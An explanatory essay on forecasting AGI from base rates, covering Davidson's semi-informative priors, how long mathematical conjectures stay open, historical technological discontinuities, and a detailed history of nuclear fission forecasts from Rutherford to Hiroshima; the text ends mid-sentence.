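Seventy years of failure have only lowered the yearly chance of AGI from 1/300 to 1/370, because someone who expected AGI to take centuries learns little from its absence so far. A forecaster who thinks AGI is very unlikely in the next ten years therefore can't rely mainly on past failure, and must believe that AGI was extremely hard to begin with. Starting with a 1/100 chance in the first year of research gives a 5.6% chance of AGI over those ten years, while starting with 1/1,000 gives 0.9%.

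Other settings matter less. One controls how quickly failures lower the estimate, and Davidson chose it by comparing the results of extreme values. After 50 failures, a yearly chance of 1/100 would fall to 1/600 at one extreme, which seemed too drastic to him, and only to 1/105 at the other, which seemed too little. The start date also makes little difference when the first-trial probability is low. Even if the count starts in 5000 BC, on the argument that people have tried to automate their work since then, the added millennia count for only about 140 to 220 modern years. This is because Davidson weights each year by the technological progress made in it, and progress was very slow for most of that time.

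Davidson based the 1/300 on four reference classes:

| Reference class | First-trial probability | How informative he finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious research field is trying to build | At least 1/3,000; cautious estimate 1/300, optimistic 1/50 | Most |
| Inventions that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| High-impact technologies that research fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, perhaps below 1/300 | Weakly |
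| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

Davidson lists 11 successes in the first class, which took a median of 75 years. The second class has only two cases. He uses the third to check the method. He assumes that researchers were working on ten transformative technologies in 2020. If each had a high yearly chance of success, several should arrive every decade, but he expects fewer than one.

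He describes all four arguments as fairly weak, but the forecast depends heavily on the choice between them. A first-trial probability of 1/50 gives a 12% chance of AGI by 2036, while 1/3,000 gives 0.5%.

### Counting researchers and computation

A year in which thousands of people work on AI should probably count for more than a year in which a few dozen do. Davidson therefore also defines a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI so far. He sets the first-trial probability so that a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research since 1930, gets the same result as when each trial is a calendar year. The number of peer-reviewed AI papers grew faster, by about 11% a year over two decades, so each year of AI research counts as roughly 2.5 years in a field growing at the average rate.

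The worked example then has about 174 failed years instead of 70, and the next decade counts as about 25 years. The ten-year chance rises from 2.6% to about 5%, less than the full factor of 2.5, because faster growth also means more failures in the past.

Davidson also tried defining a trial as a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation used to train one AI system. That amount grew by nearly 18 orders of magnitude between 1956 and 2020, as computation got cheaper and companies spent more on it. For the period to 2036, he assumed that prices would fall another hundredfold and that the largest training run would cost either $100 million or $100 billion. With the higher figure, those 16 years would contain more than a third as many trials as the previous 64. AI companies have already spent more than $100 million on a single training run.

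Davidson also needed to know how much computation a given amount of research is worth. Over seven years, better algorithms had cut the computation needed for one image-recognition result by a factor of 44, which is equivalent to about 5.5 doublings of computation. Total research effort had doubled about once in that time. He therefore treated one doubling of research as worth about five doublings of computation, though research contributes in other ways too.

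These are his estimates of the chance of AGI by 2036:

| Trial | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% more computation in the largest training run | 2% | 15% | 22% |
| All combined | 1% | 8% | 18% |

The combined estimate for AGI by 2100 is 20%, with a range from 5% to 35%. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gives 80%. Most of the gap comes from information that Davidson deliberately left out.

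### Objections to the method

A reader commenting on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, Epoch AI's explanation of the model, called the model useless because a "first trial" of AGI has no clear meaning, let alone a sensible probability. This is a fair objection to the label. But anyone can restate a first-trial probability of 1/300 as a 25% chance of AGI within a century of research, which people can debate without believing in trials.

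The model also makes AGI more likely in 1956 than in any later year, which can't be right if AGI requires many separate advances. Davidson tested the effect of requiring several independent goals, keeping the chance of success within the first century at 25%. With two goals, the calendar-year estimate for 2036 rises from 4.2% to 5.4%, and with a hundred it rises to 6.9%, because the extra goals make success less likely in the early decades and more likely later in the century. These estimates assume that we don't know how many goals remain. Someone who knew that most were unmet would give a lower figure.

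A comment on the forum version, *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, argues for earlier dates for a different reason. If the number of people interested in AI's arrival grows exponentially until it happens, most of them live shortly before it, so someone interested today should expect it soon. But interest could also grow for a while and then fade because AGI failed to arrive.

The model's most serious limitation, which Davidson acknowledges, is that it contains no information about how close AI is to AGI. In 2021 he thought this made his near-term estimates too high, because the best systems then were nowhere near AGI. By late 2026 it probably makes them too low. Between the end of 2019 and the end of 2025, the yearly chance of AGI in the worked example fell from 1/364 to 1/370, because six more years had passed without AGI. Yet over those years AI went from doing little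 useful work by itself to fixing real software and earning its makers tens of billions of dollars a year.

### How long mathematical conjectures stay open

Mathematics has the best data of Davidson's four classes, because mathematicians usually know when a problem was posed and solved. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* describes how AI Impacts collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia in 2014 and checked in 2020 which were still open.

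An average of the solution times would leave out every conjecture that nobody has solved. AI Impacts instead used the Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. An open conjecture counts as unsolved for as long as it has existed so far, and then drops out of the calculation. The results fit a curve with a half-life of 117 years closely. Half of the conjectures remain open after 117 years and a quarter after 234. The yearly chance of a solution is:

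1 − 0.5^(1/117) ≈ 0.59%, or about 1 in 170

On this curve, a conjecture that has been open for two centuries is as likely to be solved next year as a new one. That is surprising, because easy conjectures should be solved first, so those still open should be harder. The sample may hide this effect. Bergal warns that people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone solved it, that unusually hard problems may become more famous, and that the data are sparse at one end of the curve.

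Some conjectures may also be impossible to settle. Suppose 10 out of every 100 are, and the other 90 have a half-life of 117 years. After three half-lives, or 351 years, about 11 of the 90 are still open, along with the 10 impossible ones. Nearly half of the open conjectures are then impossible to settle, and the yearly chance of solving one picked at random has fallen from 0.53% to 0.31%. The longer a problem has stayed open, the more a forecaster should suspect that it cannot be settled.

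Davidson's central estimate includes a 10% chance that AGI is impossible. Adding this to the worked example changes little. After 70 years of failure, the chance that AGI is impossible rises to 12%, and the chance of AGI in the next ten years is 2.3% instead of 2.6%. The effect is much larger with Laplace's rule, which makes early success so likely that 70 failures are strong evidence that AGI is impossible. The chance that it is impossible then rises to 89%, and the ten-year chance of AGI is 1.4% instead of 12%.

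The 117-year half-life describes how fast people solved problems without AI. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (April 2026) reported that AI models, with varying amounts of human help, had solved over half of the research-level First Proof problems. Scientific American reported that AI had mostly helped with the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős by finding existing results, though in at least two cases it produced an original proof with little human input. By October, AI seems to have solved hundreds of open problems. Many of these are obscure, and nobody has published a count of AI's failures, so it is too early to calculate a new half-life. But the old one is no longer a good guide to how many famous conjectures will be solved in the next ten years.

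### How often progress jumps

Base rates can also help with the trend-line forecasts, which go wrong if progress suddenly leaps ahead. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, looked for such leaps in 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the strength of chess programs.

AI Impacts measures a discontinuity by how many years ahead of the earlier trend the progress came. If a measure that has been rising by 2 units a year goes from 600 to 800 in five years, it has made 100 years of progress in five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity large if it is at least 100 years, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point plainly broke with it.

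It found 88 jumps of at least ten years, of which 39 were large and 14 were both large and robust. Those 14 came from ten events:

- the Pyramid of Djoser
- the steamship *Great Eastern*
- the first transatlantic telegraph cable
- its replacement eight years later
- the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic
- the George Washington Bridge
- the Paris Gun, a German artillery piece of the First World War
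- nuclear weapons
- the first intercontinental ballistic missile
- a superconductor that worked at unusually high temperatures

AI Impacts found at least one large, robust jump in 32% of the trends it studied. It picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so the share among technologies in general is probably lower. *A prior for technological discontinuities* separately reports a "big" discontinuity in 12 of 50 technologies. If a third of those met AI Impacts' stricter standard, as the author supposes, the share would be 8%.

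Some of the jumps were predictable. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it must reach roughly 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic. Rockets could improve smoothly for years without affecting the speed record for delivering a weapon across the ocean, and then be far faster than every aircraft on the first successful crossing. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, points out that someone who had followed rocket speeds could have predicted this jump. AI could produce a similar jump if its reliability rose steadily until companies could leave it unsupervised.

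Jumps were more common in single features of a product, such as a ship's size, than in measures of how well a technology does its job. The 16 trends in product features averaged 4.6 jumps each, and the other 22 averaged 0.7. Neither of the two AI trends, chess ratings and errors in image recognition, had a jump of ten years or more. Grace found that 15 of the trends changed speed sharply, and that in 14 of these a change of speed coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking, but if the pattern is real, a jump is a reason to expect faster progress afterwards.

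Measuring jumps in years of progress makes them almost impossible to find in a fast-moving field. If AI's time horizon doubles every four months, ten years of progress is 30 doublings, or a factor of about a billion. An AI that went from twelve-hour tasks to year-long ones overnight would be only about two and a half years ahead of trend, and AI Impacts wouldn't count that as a discontinuity. The lack of jumps in AI's record is therefore weak evidence that AI won't change suddenly enough to catch governments unprepared.

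### Nuclear explosives: energy and cost

Nuclear weapons produced one of the largest jumps in the study. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* compares explosives by their energy per kilogram, relative to TNT. Grace (2015) calculates that this figure doubled less than twice in about 1,100 years, then more than eleven times with the first nuclear weapons. Fat Man, an early nuclear bomb, released about 4,500 times as much energy as its own weight in TNT. At the earlier rate, that much progress would have taken about 7,000 years.

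Cost gives a completely different picture. AI Impacts estimated what each explosive cost for the energy of one ton of TNT, in 2014 dollars:

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| One more early nuclear bomb, 1946 | $16,800 |
| Early nuclear bombs including development, 1946 | $111,000 |
| American weapons planned in 2013 | $400 |

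On these figures, the first nuclear bombs cost at least as much as TNT per unit of explosive energy, and much more once development costs are included. Nuclear explosives became cheap later. The comparison is rough because the conventional figures cover only the explosive material, and the price of an extra nuclear bomb comes from an anecdote. In it, a pilot told an admiral that his bomb cost about $25 million.

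In 1945, nuclear weapons brought the largest jump in the history of explosives in energy per kilogram, but perhaps no unusual change in energy per dollar. AI forecasts also depend on the choice of measure. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) requires machines to be both better and cheaper than people, so a sudden gain in ability could come years before HLMI. A state that wants the ability badly enough may accept a high price for it.

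AI Impacts attributes the abrupt jump in energy per kilogram mainly to nuclei storing far more energy than chemical bonds, although people often credit the chain reaction. Grace (2015) explains in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* that people who compare AI to a chain reaction are instead referring to how quickly a single pile of nuclear fuel goes from almost inert to highly reactive.

### The cases nobody recorded

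Historians write about inventions that worked. Davidson's 11 technologies all arrived, so their median of 75 years shows how long successful projects took and nothing about how many others failed. Suppose the 11 also averaged 75 years. That makes 11 successes in 825 years of trying, or 1 in 75 a year. Now suppose that 20 other fields each tried for a century and never succeeded:

11 / (825 + 2,000) ≈ 1/257

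The yearly rate falls by more than two-thirds, close to Davidson's 1/300. He chose his cautious estimate partly to allow for this bias, but no one knows how many failures to count. One would be human hibernation, which Kahn and Wiener expected by 2000. Many other failed goals were probably poorly recorded because researchers gave up or settled for something easier.

Selection bias can also make success look slower than it is. A conjecture that someone proves within a month rarely becomes famous, so a list of notable conjectures contains too many hard ones. Forecasters therefore can't assume that correcting for missing cases will push their AGI forecasts later.

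Even with a complete record, a forecaster would have to decide which past cases resemble AGI. Inventions that transformed society are clearly relevant, but there are almost no examples, while a broader class such as all ambitious research has plenty of examples, most of which have little in common with AGI. Davidson therefore uses several classes to avoid relying entirely on one bad comparison, but he still has to use his own judgement to weight them.

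### When current evidence should outweigh a base rate

Davidson intends his result as a starting point for forecasters to adjust using other evidence. How far the estimate should move depends on how much more likely that evidence is if AGI is near than if it is far away. The worked example gives odds of 10 to 369 for AGI within ten years, or a 2.6% chance. Evidence that is ten times as likely if AGI is that close as if it isn't would raise the chance to 21%, and evidence about 37 times as likely would raise it to 50%.

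AI's recent results may or may not be strong evidence that AGI is near. Large investments and impressive demonstrations are fairly weak evidence, since they could also occur in fields that never reach their goal. Solving open problems in mathematics is stronger evidence, but it might have happened by 2026 even if AGI were 30 years away, because mathematical answers are unusually easy to check. Success at a wide range of ordinary work would be harder to explain that way.

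A base rate deserves less weight when the conditions behind it have changed, as they have for mathematical conjectures now that AI works on them, or when better information is available about the case itself. In 1956 nobody could measure how close AI was to human ability, so forecasters had little to use except the history of other technologies. In 2026 researchers can test AI directly on the work it would have to do. Sarma and colleagues think that trends in computing power are informative about the near future because they follow from the economics of hardware, and that investment is too because investors risk their own money. Davidson's method uses little of this evidence beyond the growth in computation and research.

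Forecasters who decide in advance what would change their minds are less likely to treat each new result as a reason to disregard the historical record. Sarma and colleagues suggest that anyone who expects AGI late should reconsider if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks without help, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents still could not complete most of the company's four-to-eight-hour research tasks unaided, so projects of several weeks seem a long way off.

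## Nuclear fission, 1933 to 1945: what experts expected and what happened

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, called the idea of getting power from atoms "moonshine". Less than twelve years later the United States dropped atomic bombs on two Japanese cities. People who think AI will surprise the experts often quote Rutherford, but his remark is only the best known of many forecasts that scientists made before the bomb was built, including estimates of how much uranium it would need, how large the explosion would be and what it would cost. Some of these estimates were wrong by a factor of hundreds, and others were close.

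### Atomic energy before the neutron

Scientists knew that atoms store enormous amounts of energy decades before they knew how to release it. Radium gives off heat for years, far more than any chemical reaction could supply. Frederick Soddy, a chemist who had studied radioactivity with Rutherford, suggested in lectures to Britain's Royal Engineers that all heavy atoms might hold a similar store of energy. Whoever learned to release it, he said, could "destroy the earth if he chose". In 1913 H. G. Wells wrote *The World Set Free*, a novel in which atomic weapons favor the attacker so strongly that countries form a world government to control them.

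In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), the philosopher Toby Ord credits Wells with foreseeing much of the strategic problem. But neither Soddy nor Wells knew of a method, so they had no basis for predicting a date. Some senior physicists still doubted the underlying science. *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), a report in *Nature*, states that in 1907 Lord Kelvin had read Rutherford's book on radioactivity and was still not convinced that one element could turn into another.

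### What Rutherford said

By 1933 physicists could split light atoms. At Rutherford's laboratory in Cambridge, John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had accelerated protons to up to 700,000 electronvolts and fired them at lithium, boron and fluorine. After the laboratory first split the atom, one newspaper announced that the "limitless energy" released might transform civilisation, according to New Zealand Geographic's *The importance of being Ernest*. Such claims were the background to Rutherford's warning to the British Association in Leicester on September 11, 1933.

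*Advent calendar #23* (2011), a post on the physics blog Backreaction, quotes the next day's *Times* report. Rutherford accepted that a single reaction could release much more energy than the proton supplied, but he expected no gain on average and called the process "a very poor and inefficient way of producing energy".

The arithmetic supports him. When a proton with 0.7 million electronvolts of energy splits a lithium nucleus, the reaction releases about 17 million electronvolts, some 25 times as much. The apparatus could therefore break even only if at least one proton in 25 split a nucleus, but nearly all of them missed. Europhysics News (2011) also considers the remark correct for a single reaction, and says that only a chain reaction would change that conclusion.

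It is hard to tell how far Rutherford's dismissal extended beyond proton beams, because the press reported him in different words. In Today in Science History's *Moonshine Quotes*, he dismisses energy from breaking down the atom in general as "a very poor kind of thing". The Otago Daily Times' *Splitting of the Atom* (1933) ran under the words "A theory exploded" and didn't mention protons. In the *Nature* report, he also rules out power from atomic transmutation in general, but the report also contains a prediction that the neutron, discovered only the year before, would prove "a very powerful weapon of research". A neutron has no electric charge, so a nucleus doesn't repel it as it repels a proton.

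The historian John Jenkin has suggested that Rutherford saw this possibility and deliberately played it down to delay a terrible weapon. There is some evidence for this. Ord reports that Rutherford privately told a minister in the War Office he had "a strong hunch" nuclear energy might one day have a decisive effect on war. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* adds that he feared the release of nuclear energy before people had learned to live in peace. But he had also expressed doubts about atomic power years earlier, according to *The Power of the Atom*, a press report from his time as Sir Ernest. He may not have been hiding anything, since someone who thinks a weapon is unlikely but would be catastrophic could sensibly warn a minister and also discourage the newspapers.

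### Szilard's idea and what it lacked

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Nazi Germany for London, read about the speech in *The Times*, and it irritated him. He later said that he was crossing Southampton Row when he realised how Rutherford could be wrong. If some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each could split another nucleus, and the reaction would sustain itself.

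Szilard told the story in two versions. In one, he had the idea on September 12, as soon as he read the report. In the other, he worried about the problem for weeks and solved it in early October. The historian Lisa Jardine, in *A Point of View*, finds October more plausible but calls this surmise. Ord, who refers readers to the historian Alex Wellerstein on this point, adds that Szilard may at first have imagined a chain in which each reaction leads to only one more.

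Szilard's 1934 patent application somewhat supports that doubt. In its worked example, a carbon nucleus absorbs a hypothetical double neutron and releases a single neutron. A beryllium nucleus then absorbs the single neutron and releases another double neutron, so the chain never grows. Szilard also hoped to find an element that released more neutrons than it absorbed, and he mentioned a critical thickness above which the material would explode. But he had no evidence that such an element existed. He named uranium as a candidate because it is radioactive, which was the wrong reason. The Nuclear Museum cites Wellerstein's view that parts of the patent were scientifically wrong.

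A physicist who saw the patent in 1934 could therefore have dismissed it for good reasons. Szilard was right that a growing chain of neutrons would release energy on an industrial scale, and he took the possibility seriously enough to give the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. But he didn't know of a reaction that would produce such a chain, and his experiments failed to find one.

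Rutherford's sceptical remark helped inspire the idea that undermined it. *Failures in technology forecasting*, an essay that questions several famous examples of experts getting technology wrong, argues that this makes his error less surprising, because the breakthrough wasn't simply about to happen anyway. A reader commented on the essay that this makes technology look even harder to predict, since Rutherford could hardly have expected his scepticism to inspire a discovery.

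### Four years of unrecognised fission

Physicists first split uranium in 1934 without realising it. Enrico Fermi's team in Italy bombarded it with neutrons and believed they had made new, heavier elements. That year the German chemist Ida Noddack proposed that the nucleus might instead be breaking into large pieces. She was right, but she offered no proof and her paper had little influence. Fermi received the 1938 Nobel Prize for the supposed new elements.

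In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Germany found barium among the products of a similar experiment. A barium atom has only a little over half the mass of a uranium atom, so uranium could not have become barium by losing a few small particles. Within weeks, Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out the basic theory that a uranium nucleus that absorbs a neutron can split into two large fragments and release a great deal of energy, a process they called fission.

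Chemists could have discovered fission at any time after 1934, so the date depended heavily on who happened to check. A well-read forecaster in 1935 could have found the correct explanation in Noddack's paper, but would have had no strong reason to prefer it to the view of the most respected laboratories.

The news of fission made Szilard's idea an obvious next step. He had thought of a neutron chain reaction more than five years earlier, but the Soviet physicist Lev Landau is the only other person known to have done so before 1939. After the news, Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris and Robert Oppenheimer in California each thought of it independently within about a week, according to Ord.

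### Why a chain reaction has a threshold

Call *k* the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. If *k* is below 1, the reaction dies out. The total number of fissions that follow from a single one, counting the first, is then:

1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + … = 1/(1 − *k*)

With *k* = 0.9, a chain averages 10 fissions in total, and with *k* = 0.99 it averages 100. Neither releases useful energy, because 100 fissions use only a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁴ atoms in a kilogram of uranium. If *k* is above 1, the number of fissions grows with every generation until the fuel runs low or moves apart. At *k* = 1.01, one fission leads to a million per generation after about 1,400 generations. A small change in *k* near 1 therefore determines whether the reaction can be a source of power.

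In a bomb, *k* is well above 1. Suppose that it is exactly 2, so that the number of fissions doubles each time. A kilogram of uranium-235, the form of uranium that fissions most readily, contains:

(1,000 / 235) × 6.02 × 10²³ ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁴ atoms

Getting from one split atom to all of them takes log₂(2.6 × 10²⁴) doublings, or about 81. Each takes roughly a hundred-millionth of a second, so all 81 take less than a millionth of a second. After 71 doublings only about a thousandth of the uranium has split, so nearly all the energy comes from the last ten. In a real bomb, the explosion pushes the uranium apart before most of it can split.

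Whether *k* exceeds 1 depends on how many neutrons each fission releases and how many of them are lost. Some escape through the surface, and impurities or other forms of uranium absorb others. A larger lump loses a smaller share through its surface, since doubling its width multiplies its volume by eight but its surface by only four. The critical mass is the amount at which *k* reaches 1. Nobody could calculate it in January 1939, because the number of neutrons released per fission had not yet been measured.

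### What Fermi meant by "remote"

Szilard wanted his colleagues to keep quiet about chain reactions in case German scientists were reading. Isidor Rabi, a fellow physicist, raised this with Fermi, who had also moved to the United States by then. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, a page on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, reports that Fermi answered "Nuts!" and then said a chain reaction was only a remote possibility. When Rabi asked what "remote" meant, Fermi said ten percent. Rabi replied that ten percent isn't remote if "we may die of it".

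Less than four years later, on December 2, 1942, Fermi oversaw the first self-sustaining chain reaction, in Chicago. But his forecast may not have been bad. *Failures in technology forecasting* points out that nobody can tell from this one case whether Fermi's probabilities were generally sound. Someone who had said 50% would have given the outcome five times as much probability as Fermi did, a modest advantage on a single question.

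The word "remote" was more misleading than the number, because people who heard only the word would probably have prepared for a much smaller risk. Ord also quotes Szilard's recollection that Fermi thought it conservative to play down the chance of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it conservative to assume that one would happen and take precautions.

On April 22, 1939, Joliot-Curie's team published a measurement showing that fission released enough neutrons for a chain reaction. A week later, *The New York Times* discussed the possibility of huge fission explosions.

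### Tons or pounds

Even once physicists knew that a chain reaction was possible, they did not know whether they could build a bomb. That depended on the critical mass, and estimates of it differed enormously. The figures in this table come from Ord.

| Date | Who | Uranium |
|---|---|---|
| May 1939 | Francis Perrin, a colleague of Joliot-Curie | 44 tons as a bare sphere, or 13 tons inside a material that reflects neutrons |
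| February 1940 | Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, in Britain | "a pound or two" |
| July 1941 | The MAUD report, by a secret British committee | 10 kg for a bomb |
| August 1945 | Little Boy, the bomb dropped on Hiroshima | 64 kg, of which about 51 kg was uranium-235 |

Little Boy contained more than twice the critical mass for its design, so the true critical mass was below about 26 kg of uranium-235. Perrin's lower estimate was more than 400 times that figure. Frisch and Peierls's estimate was too low by a factor of at most 60, and the MAUD report's 10 kg was too low by a factor of at most about 2.6.

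Better arithmetic was part of the reason for the change, but the early estimates were too high largely because they described a device that nobody ended up building. Frisch and Peierls were the first to consider fast neutrons in fairly pure uranium-235. Most physicists had thought of slow neutrons, which uranium absorbs more easily. But in a bomb that relied on slow neutrons, the heat would drive the uranium apart before much of it had split. The American program overlooked this for two years, until the British pointed it out.

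These estimates also shaped how people imagined the weapon. When Szilard and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in August 1939, they gave the example of a bomb carried into a port by boat, as Jardine recounts. Six months later Frisch and Peierls described a much smaller bomb, and their memorandum led the British government to set up the MAUD committee.

### The yield was about right and the cost was not

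Natural uranium contains only 0.7% uranium-235, and no chemical reaction can separate it from the rest. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, concluded in 1939 that nobody could make a bomb "unless you turn the United States into one huge factory". He was right that separating the isotopes was the hardest part, but he underestimated how much of it an industrial economy could afford. At its peak in 1944, the American program cost 0.4% of national output and employed about 125,000 people, 0.2% of the workforce. Its total cost of $1.83 billion equaled nine days of American war spending.

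The MAUD report, by contrast, made the bomb look cheap. The table compares its forecasts with the American results that Ord gives. The figures per kilogram are calculated from Ord's, using 10 kg of uranium-235 per bomb for the forecast and 51 kg for Little Boy.

| | MAUD forecast, 1941 | Result | Result ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosive energy per bomb | 3,600 tons of TNT | about 13,000 tons | 3.6 |
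| Explosive energy per kilogram | 360 tons of TNT | about 250 tons | 0.7 |
| Cost of plant | $20 million | at least $870 million | 44 |
| Running cost per bomb | $1.4 million | $97 million | 69 |
| Plant cost per kilogram of yearly output | $0.2 million | $2.8 million | 14 |
| Running cost per kilogram | $0.14 million | $1.9 million | 14 |

Four years before Hiroshima, British scientists had predicted the energy per kilogram to within about 40%. Their cost forecasts were far less accurate, though the usual comparison overstates the error because it doesn't adjust for output. Their report assumed a plant that could produce 100 kg of uranium-235 a year, enough for ten bombs. By the end of the war, the American plants were producing roughly 300 kg a year, enough for six Little Boys. Per kilogram, plant and running costs were both about 14 times the forecast.

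Part of the remaining error in the cost estimate arose because the Americans were in a hurry. They built several kinds of separation plant at once because they didn't know which would work, and learned only late in the war that running them in sequence was much more efficient. They also gave up on centrifuges. After the war, small teams made centrifuges work with existing engineering techniques, and they proved about 50 times as efficient as the other methods. The MAUD committee's estimate may therefore have been less wrong for a project that wasn't rushed.

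### Discovery, commitment and industry

Ord arranges everything the bomb required as a tree. At the top are three requirements, all of them necessary: the basic concepts, major political commitment and the development of the bomb itself. The basic concepts are fission and the chain reaction. Developing the bomb could follow either of two routes:

- A uranium bomb needed uranium-235, which meant separating it by at least one workable method, and a fairly simple gun that fired one piece of uranium into another.
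- A plutonium bomb needed a reactor to make plutonium, a chemical process to extract it, and an implosion design that used explosives to squeeze the plutonium from all sides.

The distinction between steps that are all necessary and steps that are alternatives matters for a forecast. Suppose that in 1942 each route had a 50% chance of producing a bomb in time, and that success on one said nothing about the other. The chance that at least one would work was then:

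1 − (0.5 × 0.5) = 75%

If the bomb had needed both routes, the chance would have been 25%. The two weren't actually independent, since both required natural uranium and a government willing to pay. But having a second route protected the program from surprises. The plutonium from reactors turned out to contain an impurity that would have made a gun-type bomb fizzle. By luck, the Americans had already thought of implosion. Ord suspects that if they had foreseen the problem earlier, they might have abandoned plutonium, even though it eventually gave them more bombs for about a third of the money.

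Scientific mistakes could keep a country from pursuing a workable reactor design for years. British and German scientists both measured graphite wrongly and concluded that it wouldn't work in a reactor. The Americans corrected the British, but the Germans never found the error and came to depend on heavy water from a single plant in Norway. Soviet physicists measured graphite correctly but assumed that the uranium should be spread evenly through it, which works only with enriched uranium. Ord considers these steps fairly easy, but the mistakes lasted because nobody went back to check a conclusion that had ruled something out.

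Political commitment came much later than the science justified, a delay nobody could have predicted from the physics. Roosevelt's government responded to the letter from Szilard and Einstein by setting up a committee with little money. The committee's chairman, Lyman Briggs, received the MAUD report but filed it away without showing it to the committee's scientists. The physicist Mark Oliphant had to fly over from Britain to find out why nobody had replied. The Americans spent about $15 million in the three years before September 1942 and more than a hundred times as much in the next three.

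Most of the money then went on industrial work. The plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which mainly enriched uranium, took 60% of the budget, while all the scientific research took 8%. The research mattered more than its share of the budget suggests, because talented physicists were scarce and no government could have trained many more before the war ended. But a project is easier to schedule when most of the remaining work is construction than when it still depends on a new idea.

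The United States dropped its uranium bomb on August 6, 1945, and its plutonium bomb on August 9. Ord sees the three-day gap as evidence of very accurate timetabling, though he allows that it was partly coincidence. The gap probably makes the timetabling look more accurate than it was, because the military chose when to use the bombs and the project had already tested a plutonium device on July 16. Managers could also move money and people to whichever route was falling behind, so the timetable was partly a target they spent heavily to meet.

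### Who knew before Hiroshima

Most people learned from the news about Hiroshima that atomic bombs existed, but the idea was not new to them. Some knowledge of fission was already public, contrary to common belief (Wellerstein, 2014, *Death dust, 1941*). Newspapers discussed chain reactions within months of the discovery of fission, and by the early 1940s science journalists and science fiction writers regularly wrote about atomic bombs.

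Governments kept their progress secret. *Failures in technology forecasting*, which acknowledges relying on quick searches for this part, says that most people on the American project didn't know its purpose, and that Harry Truman learned of the bomb only when he became president. Officials and scientists in Britain, Germany and the Soviet Union knew about their own programs, and some of them knew about the others. When well-known physicists stopped publishing, Soviet scientists realised that the Americans must be working on a bomb.

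### What was forecastable at each stage

In 1933 a careful physicist could at best have forecast that atomic power, and perhaps atomic bombs, would be possible if some element released more neutrons than it absorbed. Szilard had the advantage of knowing to watch for such an element. Physicists had no theory that could settle whether one existed, and they had not yet examined how most elements responded to neutrons. A reasonable forecast would have been a small chance spread over many decades. Rutherford was too confident when he dismissed atomic power as "moonshine", and a confident prediction of a bomb by 1945 would also have been unjustified.

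The outlook for a chain reaction changed within four months, between Hahn and Strassmann's discovery of barium in irradiated uranium in December 1938 and the Paris team's count of the neutrons released per fission in April 1939. By spring, estimates from the previous autumn were badly out of date. Physicists could now say that a chain reaction would probably work, but not whether a bomb would weigh pounds or tons, or whether any country could afford one. They also didn't know that a world war would soon make governments willing to spend almost any amount on new weapons.

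The MAUD report of July 1941 gave readers good reason to think that a bomb would work and a fair idea of how powerful it would be. The date was still uncertain because it depended on when a government rich enough to build the plants decided to do so. Even someone who accurately estimated the work involved would have struggled to predict the date without knowing that the American copy of the report was sitting in Briggs's files.

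By 1944 the plants at Oak Ridge were taking shape, and the project's leaders could estimate when a uranium bomb would be ready from how much uranium-235 they expected to produce. The plutonium bomb was less certain, since implosion was exceptionally difficult and might not have worked in time without a handful of specialists. Outsiders lacked these production figures, and American physicists had stopped publishing their most relevant results, so a scientist who relied on the open journals in 1944 had little more evidence for estimating a date than in the spring of 1939.

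## What the fission case can and cannot show about AI

Writers on AI use the fission story to support at least four separate arguments:

- When experts confidently deny that a technology is near, their denial is only weak evidence. Ord argues this, and so does Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who wrote the leading AI textbook with Peter Norvig.
- AI could surprise nearly everyone, because no warning sign will convince people beforehand. Yudkowsky, in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, made this argument in 2017.
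- Knowing that a technology is possible doesn't tell anyone when it will arrive. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue this on the website of their 2025 book, If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, and Russell makes a similar point.
- AI research may have a threshold, like the point at which a chain reaction sustains itself, after which progress becomes much faster. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that AI's abilities could cascade with very little warning.

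These arguments need different evidence, so one can fail without affecting the rest.

### How much an expert's denial is worth

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord writes that denials by eminent scientists are a reason to be sceptical of a technology, "but not to bet our lives against it". Michael Aird quotes the passage in *Failures in technology forecasting* and agrees with the conclusion, though not with all of Ord's evidence. The argument holds only if eminent scientists fairly often dismissed technologies that were close, and if today's AI experts are no better than they were at judging what is close.

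In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, Russell criticises the reasons experts give for not worrying. A report by a group of AI researchers claimed, without argument, that superhuman robots were probably not even possible. Russell suspects that the researchers were defending their field against what they saw as an attack.

Bayes' rule shows how much a denial should change a forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives a technology a 20% chance of being near. Experts deny that it is near in 90% of cases where it is far off, and in 40% of cases where it really is near. After a denial, the chance that it is near is:

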